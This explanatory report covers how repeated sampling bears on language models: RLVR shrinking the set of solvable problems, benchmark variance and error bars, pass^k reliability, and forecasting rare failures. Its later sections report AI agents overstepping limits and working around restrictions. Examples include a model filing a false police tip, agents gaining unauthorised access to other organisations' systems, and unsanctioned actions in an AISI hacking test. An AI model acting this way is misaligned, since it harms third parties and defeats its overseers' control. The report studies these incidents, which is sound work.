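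Yang's theory attributes the spread partly to how the wrong attempts are distributed. Suppose the right answer has an 11 percent probability, and training squares every answer's probability and rescales the results. If the errors are scattered over 89 answers with 1 percent each, the right answer rises to 58 percent. If one wrong answer has 60 percent, its probability grows and the right answer falls to 3 percent. Real training also rewards right answers directly, but concentrating the errors on one answer still works against that reward.

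The lost problems fit this explanation. They made up about 2 to 3 percent of the problems for the models whose curves crossed. More than 99 percent of attempts at them ended normally with an answer, so the token limit did not cause these failures. For the two 1.5-billion-parameter models in the 32,000-token test, a single wrong answer accounted for 51 to 58 percent of attempts at the lost problems, compared with 32 percent on similarly hard problems the models still solved. In half the cases, this answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

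On one olympiad problem, the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, although the right answer is 179/250. Its working sometimes included the crucial overlap between two regions, but then went back to the simpler calculation that ignores it.

ProRL seldom solved the lost problems even when it was given the start of a correct solution. Yang took correct solutions that the base model had written for nine of these problems, gave ProRL the beginning of each, and let it write the rest. None of the continuations succeeded when ProRL was given up to 128 tokens, and 17 percent succeeded when it was given 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution.

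When Yang removed the lost problems from the comparison, the crossings disappeared. At the largest number of attempts, this is true by definition, because the remaining problems can only favour the trained model. The crossings remained in a more informative control, which removed equally many of the base model's hardest solved problems regardless of how the trained model did on them.

Most of the hard problems became easier after reinforcement learning. The base model had solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. ProRL never solved 44 percent of these, but on the rest its median success rate was seven times the base model's. The unsolved problems by themselves are weak evidence that training did harm, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 128 would go unsolved in another 128 attempts 37 percent of the time.

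Public models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Yang also trained several versions of one base model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test covered 3,000 new problems, with 4,096 attempts at each of the hardest 700. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they were behind by 10 to 17 problems. The switch from ahead to behind was statistically supported for only one of the four. A fifth version, trained on written solutions instead, stayed ahead of the base model throughout and led by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts. GRPO cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18 to about 4, while training on written solutions cut it to just under 9.

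### Two explanations for the losses

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) attributes the losses to problems the base model rarely solves, with success rates between about 0.2 and 10 percent. Most groups of eight attempts at such a problem contain few successes or none, so training seldom reinforces the right solution. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights and concentrates probability on the model's usual continuations. Before training can reinforce the rare solution, it may become too unlikely to appear.

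A shortage of successful attempts cannot fully explain why a model stops solving some problems after reinforcement learning. The AIME problem that the model could no longer solve after ProRL training had a success rate of 11 percent beforehand, and at that rate a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 60 percent of the time.

Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to continued training on problems that the model already solves sometimes. If one attempt in eight is right, the estimated success rate is 12.5 percent, and pass@256 at that rate is practically 100 percent. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions.

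Researchers used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the same mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it eventually lost more problems than it gained.

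### Training that protects rare solutions

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Suqin Yuan and colleagues also propose a method that concentrates training on problems with few successes. A problem with no successes in eight attempts gets about three times the weight of a problem with one, and problems with four or more get no weight. Unlike GRPO, the method gives every wrong attempt a fixed penalty, which shifts probability to other answers, so it can learn even when every attempt in a group fails. Pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four tests, though pass@1 rose slightly less than with GRPO.

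Zhou takes the opposite approach to problems that the base model fails in all eight attempts. The method ignores the rewards for these problems and instead penalises the model being trained for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Zhou reports a pass@256 of 73.0 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for GRPO and 69.1 percent for the base model.

These figures need an independent check. Zhou's scores for the base model and one GRPO run on two benchmarks match those of Yue and colleagues to the first decimal at both 1 and 256 attempts, although the two papers describe different batch sizes and training lengths. Separate experiments are unlikely to match this closely. Zhou's tables also list about 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only about 201 overall.

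*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) changes how training adjusts the weights. At regular intervals, training shifts the weights slightly in the direction that hurts performance most, works out the best correction from there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without much loss of performance. Kim and colleagues argue that it also keeps training from concentrating on a few solutions.

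For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved by the base model but not by the trained one fell from 6.3 percent with GRPO to 2.8 percent. Across models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, average pass@256 in mathematics rose by 1 to 3 points, with little change in pass@1. The evidence is still thin because three of the five mathematics tests have only 30 problems each and the two methods' uncertainty ranges mostly overlap.

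### From small open models to the frontier

All the models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. In Yang's cleanest test, the evidence supported a loss in the two smaller models but not in the two larger ones. Their training also differed, so size may not be the reason. None of the experiments covers agents that use tools over many steps, though people often use leading models this way.

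Testing a leading model in the same way would require the version from before its reinforcement learning, which companies seldom release. New models have solved problems that all earlier ones failed, as GPT-6 Astra did on FrontierMath Tier 4. But a new model may be built on a better base model and have other new training, so its success doesn't show what reinforcement learning added.

The possible loss hardly matters to someone who makes only a few attempts. In Yang's two supported crossings, the trained model was clearly ahead for the first ten attempts and only about 2 points behind after 128. The loss matters more to someone who runs hundreds of attempts with a reliable checker. It also matters to developers who plan further rounds of GRPO, because the next round has nothing to reinforce on a problem that the model no longer solves in any attempt.

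## How does run-to-run variation distort benchmark scores?

Many of the gaps between base and trained models are only a few percentage points, and luck alone can produce gaps of that size. Suppose a model solves each problem on a 30-problem test like AIME half the time. Its scores average 50 percent, but a single run's score has a standard deviation of 9 points, and two runs differ by at least 10 points about half the time. Averaging 16 runs reduces the standard deviation to 2.3 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

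How much a benchmark score varies between runs depends on the model's success rate on each problem. The result of one attempt at a problem with success rate *p* has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest at a success rate of 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. A model that always solves the same 15 of 30 problems and never solves the other 15 therefore scores exactly 50 percent in every run, whereas the score of a model with a 50 percent chance on each problem varies around that average.

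### Lucky attempts and lucky problems

That steady score could still mislead, because another 30 problems might have been easier or harder for the model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random draw from a large supply of similar ones. At the time, most benchmark reports gave no error bars at all. Miller's formula separates the two kinds of luck:

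variance of the score = (*V* + *L* / *K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of problems and *K* is the number of attempts at each. *V* is the variance of the success rates across problems, and *L* is the average of *p* × (1 − *p*). The square root of the result is the standard error, which is how far the measured score typically lies from the model's true average over the whole supply of problems. Someone who cares only about the *n* problems in the test can leave out *V*.

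In one of Miller's examples, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, which makes *V* 1/12 and *L* 1/6. For a test with 30 such problems, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Attempts per problem | For these 30 problems | For all problems of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 5.3 |

Adding problems to a benchmark reduces both the error from run-to-run variation and the 5.3 points of standard error that come from the choice of problems, which extra attempts at the same problems can't remove. A researcher who can run 480 attempts gets a standard error of 5.6 points from 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, and 2.3 points from one attempt at each of 480 problems. However, the second design requires someone to write another 450 problems.

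A benchmark score is less precise when its questions are related than when the same number of questions are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several answers wrong at once. In Miller's data, accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Are 10,000 attempts worth only two?

Bay and Yearick argue that 10,000 attempts per problem are worth about two for estimating a benchmark score. They calculate the effective number of attempts as

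*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × ρ)

where ρ equals *V* / (*V* + *L*), the share of the variance that comes from differences between problems. As *K* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. In Miller's example ρ is 1/3, so no number of attempts is worth more than three. In the data of Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on two mathematics tests, which puts the limit between 1.6 and 2.5.

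This is Miller's formula in another form, and it is correct for estimating performance on the wider population of problems that the benchmark samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, where ρ was 0.48, increasing the attempts per problem from one to 10,000 lowers the standard error by only 31 percent.

For the success rate on just the problems in the test, *V* drops out and 10,000 attempts cut the error to a hundredth. Bay and Yearick write in their conclusion that 10,000 attempts on a single problem have the precision of about two, which is wrong if the aim is to measure the success rate on that problem. Elsewhere they limit the claim to estimating a benchmark from varied problems. Eleven attempts put GPT-5.4's success rate on Naskręcki's problem between 0.2 and 41 percent. If the true rate is one in eleven, 10,000 attempts would measure it to within about 0.6 percentage points. Bay and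 Yearick also compared five sets of 256 attempts at the same problems, and the success rates differed between sets hardly more than chance would predict.

Which error matters depends on what the score is for. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where only those questions count. The same is true of open problems such as the Erdős conjectures. But most people use a benchmark score to judge how a model will do on problems outside the test. If one model always answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another always answers 52, their scores don't vary between runs, but the lead could easily reverse on another 100 questions.

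### Two models on the same problems

Much of the luck in the choice of problems cancels out when two models are tested on the same problems. If the problems happen to be easy, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly changes. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each problem and measuring how much the differences vary.

Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar scores also tend to find the same questions hard. HumanEval, with its 164 programming tasks, shows how much the method of comparison matters. For two models that each solve about half the tasks, the table gives the gap needed for statistical significance, which means that two equally good models would show a gap this large less than 5 percent of the time:

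| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Overall scores, one attempt per task | 11 points |
| Overall scores, averaged over many attempts | 8 |
| Task by task, one attempt per task | 8 |
| Task by task, averaged over many attempts | 2 to 4 |

In a paired comparison, randomness in the attempts usually adds more error than the choice of problems, so the effective number of attempts can rise well above two. Wang's strongest example uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, to compare two versions of a model saved during training. The choice of problems contributed about a sixth as much error as the attempts did, which puts the limit on the effective number of attempts at 37.

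Readers of published scores seldom have the results for each problem, but they can use Wang's rule of thumb. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of the gap between two models is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of problems. With 500 problems and scores near 50 percent, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points is weak evidence that one model is better.

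### Why a lower temperature is no remedy

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get the same score every time. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 100 percent. This removes the luck in the attempts but triples *V*, the variance in success rates between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error of a single run stays the same, and further attempts can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern in real data from a programming test. The total error was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but it came mostly from the problems at 0.2 and mostly from the attempts at 0.8.

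With agents, luck in the attempts can still change a benchmark score by several points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two different agent programs. They tested every combination ten times at the recommended temperature and ten times at 0, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6 points, and it was no smaller at temperature 0. The lower temperature also reduced one model's score: DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent with the simpler agent program.

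Two of the runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning about a fix to Django, a web framework. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

The number of runs depends on the size of the gain that researchers want to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated it for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiment. The table shows how many runs each agent needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

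| Real gain | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The figures are roughly 16 × (standard deviation / gain)², so halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. They account only for random variation between attempts at the same repairs. Thirty-six runs could be enough to show that one agent is a point better on these 500 repairs, but the same gain might not appear on other repairs.

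A standard deviation calculated from only a few overall scores is unreliable, so Wang recommends calculating it from the results on each problem. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the variance estimate from overall scores was 500 times as variable as the estimate from per-problem results.

### How often do rankings flip?

Small tests with close competitors are the worst case. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The original reports had used anywhere from 1 to 64 attempts per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model ten times on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table shows some of the models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, with the standard deviation of single runs after each average:

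| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The large gains reported for the Open-RS models almost disappeared in the retest. STILL-3 gained 6 points on AIME 2024 but less than 2 on AIME 2025, so the size of its gain depended on the choice of problems.

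Hochlehnert and colleagues also point out that the gains from recent training methods fall within the range of the base model's single runs. One run of each model therefore could not have separated them, but averages of ten runs vary less and can detect smaller gains. DeepScaleR's average on AIME 2024 is 8.3 points above the base model's, about three times the standard error of that gap, and Hochlehnert and colleagues accept this gain as real. If each model were run only once, the base model would still score higher about 15 percent of the time.

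The paper gives the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points. If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 problems can be at most about 9 points, so the 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. The largest standard deviation for AIME 2024 in the paper's main results is 8.9 points.

Larger differences between systems make flips rarer but don't rule them out. For *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each system 30 times on six tasks. On one task, HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the leading prompting method beat a close rival in 77 percent of comparisons between single runs, and the leading model beat a close rival in 88 percent.

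Among current models too, the leader can stay the same from run to run while lower ranks change. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models three times each on 555 office tasks, such as refunds and payments. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first every time, ahead of Claude Opus 5 by 0.9, 3.2 and 2.6 points. If the two were equally good, one of them would still beat the other in all three runs a quarter of the time, so the size of the later leads is better evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash is stronger than the three wins are. Further down, GPT-5.5 rose from joint fifth to joint second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from joint tenth to fifth.

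A model can also get the same score in two runs while solving different tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 15 tasks went from success to failure and 15 went from failure to success.

The number of problems also mattered in other recent tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, reports three evaluations per benchmark. Almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than a point, and the highest standard deviation, 4.2 points, came from a test with only 100 questions. On the 31 particle physics tasks of *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), five runs of the same model differed by up to three tasks, and the paper warns against ranking models only one or two tasks apart.

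Some rankings hardly change between runs. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), five runs of each model never differed by more than 1.6 points, and the order of the models stayed the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines leaderboards on which another language model judges the answers. Across ten repetitions of the main judge's evaluation, no model's overall result against the baseline switched between a win and a loss, and the top five models stayed the same. However, one pair in the middle of the table swapped places in 4 of the 10 repetitions. The test repeated only the judging, so variation in the models' own answers would add to this instability.

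### Reporting the best run

A model's best score from several runs is almost always higher than its average, and the gap grows with the number of runs. For the model with a 50 percent chance of solving each of 30 problems, the best of ten runs averages about 64 percent. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9 percent with one of the agent programs, but its best run reached 26.4 percent. A researcher who compared that run with another model's average would be crediting Qwen3-32B with 2.5 points that came from luck.

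Choosing between settings can inflate a benchmark score even when nobody hides a bad run. If a developer tries 20 settings that make no difference and publishes the highest score, that score is the best of 20 runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, it will be almost 3 points too high on average. Reporting the score from a fresh run with the chosen setting would remove this bias.

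Best-run scores also make unreliable systems look as good as reliable ones. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80 on a task about expense claims. Qwen scored 0.10 on another run, even though the software started in the same state.

### Comparing different numbers of attempts

Comparing one model's pass@k score with another's pass@1 score is a poor way to judge which model is better. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent and Devstral-2 had 34.9 percent with the same agent program. DeepSWE's pass@5 was 52.9 percent, so a chart comparing that with Devstral's pass@1 would show DeepSWE 18 points ahead, even though the two models had nearly equal pass@1 scores. Devstral's pass@5 was about 60 percent at temperature 0, so it would lead if both models were given five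 attempts.

The same caution applies to any score that comes from a vote or a scoring model. A majority vote over 64 attempts returns one answer per problem, so its result looks like a pass@1 score, but it takes 64 times as many attempts. The reader needs to know how many attempts the model made and how the final answer was chosen from them.

### Guessing

Pass@k rewards guessing when there are few possible answers. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 25 percent chance of being right on one try, but a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

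| Possible answers | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The bottom row applies to AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Ten random guesses per problem would barely raise the score, but a thousand would include the right answer 63 percent of the time.

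Language models don't guess evenly among the options, and a model that always repeats its first choice gains nothing from more tries. In the experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues, llama-3.3-70b hardly ever changed its letter between tries. At temperature 1.0, the base version of Llama-3-8B gave the same letter at least nine times out of ten on only 11 percent of questions. Its pass@10 would therefore include many answers that were correct by chance, and it could look more capable than a more consistent and much more accurate model. This makes pass@k on a multiple-choice test hard to interpret unless someone also checks the reasoning, as Wen and colleagues did for mathematics.

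### Attempts that nobody reports

A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate unless it also includes the failures. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them.

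When a model solves a problem from a single prompt, nobody guided it along the way, but it may have made many attempts, because the same prompt can be run any number of times. A model with a 9.3 percent success rate on every problem would solve 372 of 4,000 with one attempt at each, while a model with a 1 percent success rate would solve about 380 with ten attempts at each. The two lists of solved problems would look alike, but a mathematician using the weaker model on a new problem would need about ten times as many attempts.

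Human help between attempts makes the count even harder. First Proof is a test in which mathematicians pose questions from their own research before publishing the answers. In the first round, OpenAI ran its own model and said it had suggested retries to the model. Someone who suggests a retry has judged that the earlier attempt was not good enough, which is part of a verifier's work. The result then depends on the expert's judgement as well as the model, and a user without an expert may do worse. In the second round, the organisers ran the models themselves, so they could apply the same rules to every model and record the failures.

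### What a score should come with

Miller recommends reporting the number of problems and the standard error with every score, along with the number of independent groups if the problems are related. A report comparing two models should also give the paired difference and its standard error. Hochlehnert and colleagues ask researchers to run small tests such as AIME at least ten times and to share their code, prompts and outputs. Bjarnason and colleagues would add pass@k and the stricter pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed.

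The cases above call for a few more details:

- how many attempts the model made at each problem, and whether the score is an average, a best run, a vote or pass@k
- whether the error bar covers only the problems in the test or also the wider supply
- the temperature, the token limit and the agent program
- every problem that the model tried, including those it failed
- any retry, hint or selection by a person.

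Developers can cover much of this by publishing the result of every attempt at every problem. As Wang points out, outsiders can then calculate the error bars even if the original report left them out.

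## When does running a model several times help its users, and when is variation a danger?

Whether repeated attempts help depends on how hard it is to check a result and whether a failed attempt does harm. A programmer with a good test suite can use a model that fails 19 times out of 20, running it until a program passes and deleting the rest. But if a hotel lets an agent issue refunds, even one failure in 20 may make the agent too unreliable, because every failure reaches a customer.

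### What a solved task costs

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The average cost is therefore

cost per solved task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / *p*

Suppose each attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, so a user needs 20 attempts on average. If a program checks each result for one cent, a solved task costs an average of $10.20. If a person paid $60 an hour spends half an hour on each check, the average rises to $610. Someone who could do the whole task by hand in four hours would charge $240 at the same rate, so repeated attempts save money only if the program does the checking.

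The checking cost also affects which model to choose. Suppose a stronger model costs ten times as much per attempt and succeeds ten times as often:

| Model | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Solved task, automatic check | Solved task, human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.50 | 5% | $10.20 | $610 |
| Strong | $5.00 | 50% | $10.02 | $70 |

With the automatic check, the two models cost almost the same. With the human check, the cheap model costs nearly nine times as much, because the person has to read 20 results instead of two. That reading alone costs $600 per solved task.

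These figures are averages, and they assume that the checker never accepts a wrong result. At a success rate of 5 percent, there is a 36 percent chance that the first 20 attempts all fail, so users should set a spending limit in advance.

Machine-checked mathematics meets both conditions for repeated attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts at the Erdős conjectures cost more than $44,000 for each conjecture settled, but Lean rejected the failures automatically. A mathematician would have needed about eight months to find the mistakes in the 172 failed attempts at 56 of the conjectures, at one day per attempt. The failures also did no harm, since nobody relies on a proof that Lean has rejected. A person has to check the formal statement only once per conjecture, however many attempts are made.

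### Ten successes in a row

The hotel needs its agent to succeed every time, so pass@k is the wrong measure for it. The stricter pass^k is the share of tasks for which all *k* attempts are correct. For a single task with success rate *p*, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p*ᵏ:

| Success rate | 3 in a row | 10 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
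| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

An agent with a 90 percent success rate has a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the agent would have to fail about a tenth as often.

pass^k also depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task has a pass^10 of 35 percent. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^10 of 90 percent. The second agent is easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy cannot distinguish these two agents.

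Researchers estimate pass^k from *n* runs with *c* successes by counting the groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 groups of eight trials contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2 percent, which the paper presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17 percent. With ten trials, the estimate can only be 0, 2.2, 20 or 100 percent, so one more success would have raised it to 20 percent. A reliable estimate needs many more trials than *k*.

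### How consistent are agents?

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. An agent talks with customers and uses a database to issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the agents' accuracy rose considerably, but their consistency did not reliably improve.

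Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it. For each task with a measured success rate *p*, they calculated

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

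and averaged the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both tests. A broader reliability score also covers reworded instructions, technical faults and the agents' confidence in their own work. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

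Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also contribute, since a weak model that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score on that task.

Counting successes avoids that problem. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working through the agent program Claude Code, attempted every task three times:

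| Tasks | Average success rate | At least one success (pass@3) | Three successes (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 easy | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| 41 medium | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% |
| 34 hard | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

The agent solved 11 of the hard tasks at least once. The averages imply that it solved nine of these in only one of three runs, one in two runs and one in all three. A user who can check the results could therefore get more than twice as many hard tasks solved by running the agent three times instead of once. Without a check, the user could rarely trust a single run.

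Coding agents show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), their pass@3 scores are typically two to three times their pass^3 scores.

Consistency also varies with the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analytical tasks in groups labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 "go" tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 15 in all three. It was less consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved each "stop" task either in all three attempts or in none.

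Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a 50 percent success rate gets three in a row one time in eight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing more runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly, and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. An agent needs 299 successes without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its success rate on similar tasks is at least 99 percent.

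Developers could also use a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k to identify where further training might help, because the model already finds a solution some of the time. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k does not predict or limit how well the model will do after training.

### Attempts that nobody can throw away

If a chatbot writes a bad spreadsheet formula, an office worker can delete it and ask again. If an agent emails the wrong reminder to a customer, a second attempt can send a correction but can't unsend the first email. The same goes for payments, submitted forms and files deleted without a backup.

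The cost per solved task should therefore include the damage from failures. With a success rate of *p*, an agent fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before it succeeds, or 19 times when *p* is 5 percent. If one failure in ten causes $200 of damage, the damage averages $380 per solved task. This raises the cost of the task with an automatic check from $10.20 to $390.20. At a success rate of 90 percent, the damage would average about $2 per solved task.

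An ordinary test can have lasting effects. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic notified them in October.

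Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the impact of the known cases as minimal. But if a test in which the model sent the police a false tip had been repeated to measure the model's reliability, each run could have sent another.

Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. An agent that does this makes repeated attempts within a single run, on live systems, with no one reviewing the failures in between.

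A user can often separate the repeatable part of a task from the irreversible part. An agent can draft ten versions of an email, and a person can choose one to send. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because people review their work in this way. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

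Review doesn't help if the agent can do harm before anyone sees the result. To guard against this, the user can give the agent a copy of the data and block its access to live systems, but the block has to work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

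### Failures too rare for a test

A developer might test an agent a thousand times before release, and its customers might then run it a million times. If a fault occurs in one run out of 10,000, these are the chances of seeing it:

| Runs | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
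| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 100 |

The thousand-run test would miss the fault nine times out of ten, and customers would then encounter it about a hundred times. A test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of runs. After a thousand clean runs, the true rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million runs.

Anthropic found the first three of its cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A sample of a hundred transcripts would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including one of them. Searches can also miss failures, as Anthropic's did when it left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A later scan of roughly 481 million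 transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A failure that is rare overall may be common in particular situations. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on one hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

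The right test for a rare fault depends on whether any prompt can trigger it or only certain ones. If every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the fault, running one prompt many times will eventually reveal it. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers it every time and the others never do, repeating the same few prompts will almost certainly miss it, so the developer needs a greater variety of prompts.

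### Forecasting failures from a smaller test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting failures that a test is too small to show. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they start from the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if the model refuses on the first try. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

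1. Collect a test set of, for example, 1,000 prompts of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each prompt.
3. Fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected after release.

If *q* is the highest elicitation probability to expect among *n* prompts, the curve is

−ln *q* ≈ *A* × *n*⁻ˢ

where the fit determines the positive numbers *A* and *s*. It has the same form as the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to pass@k, but here *n* counts different prompts instead of attempts at one problem.

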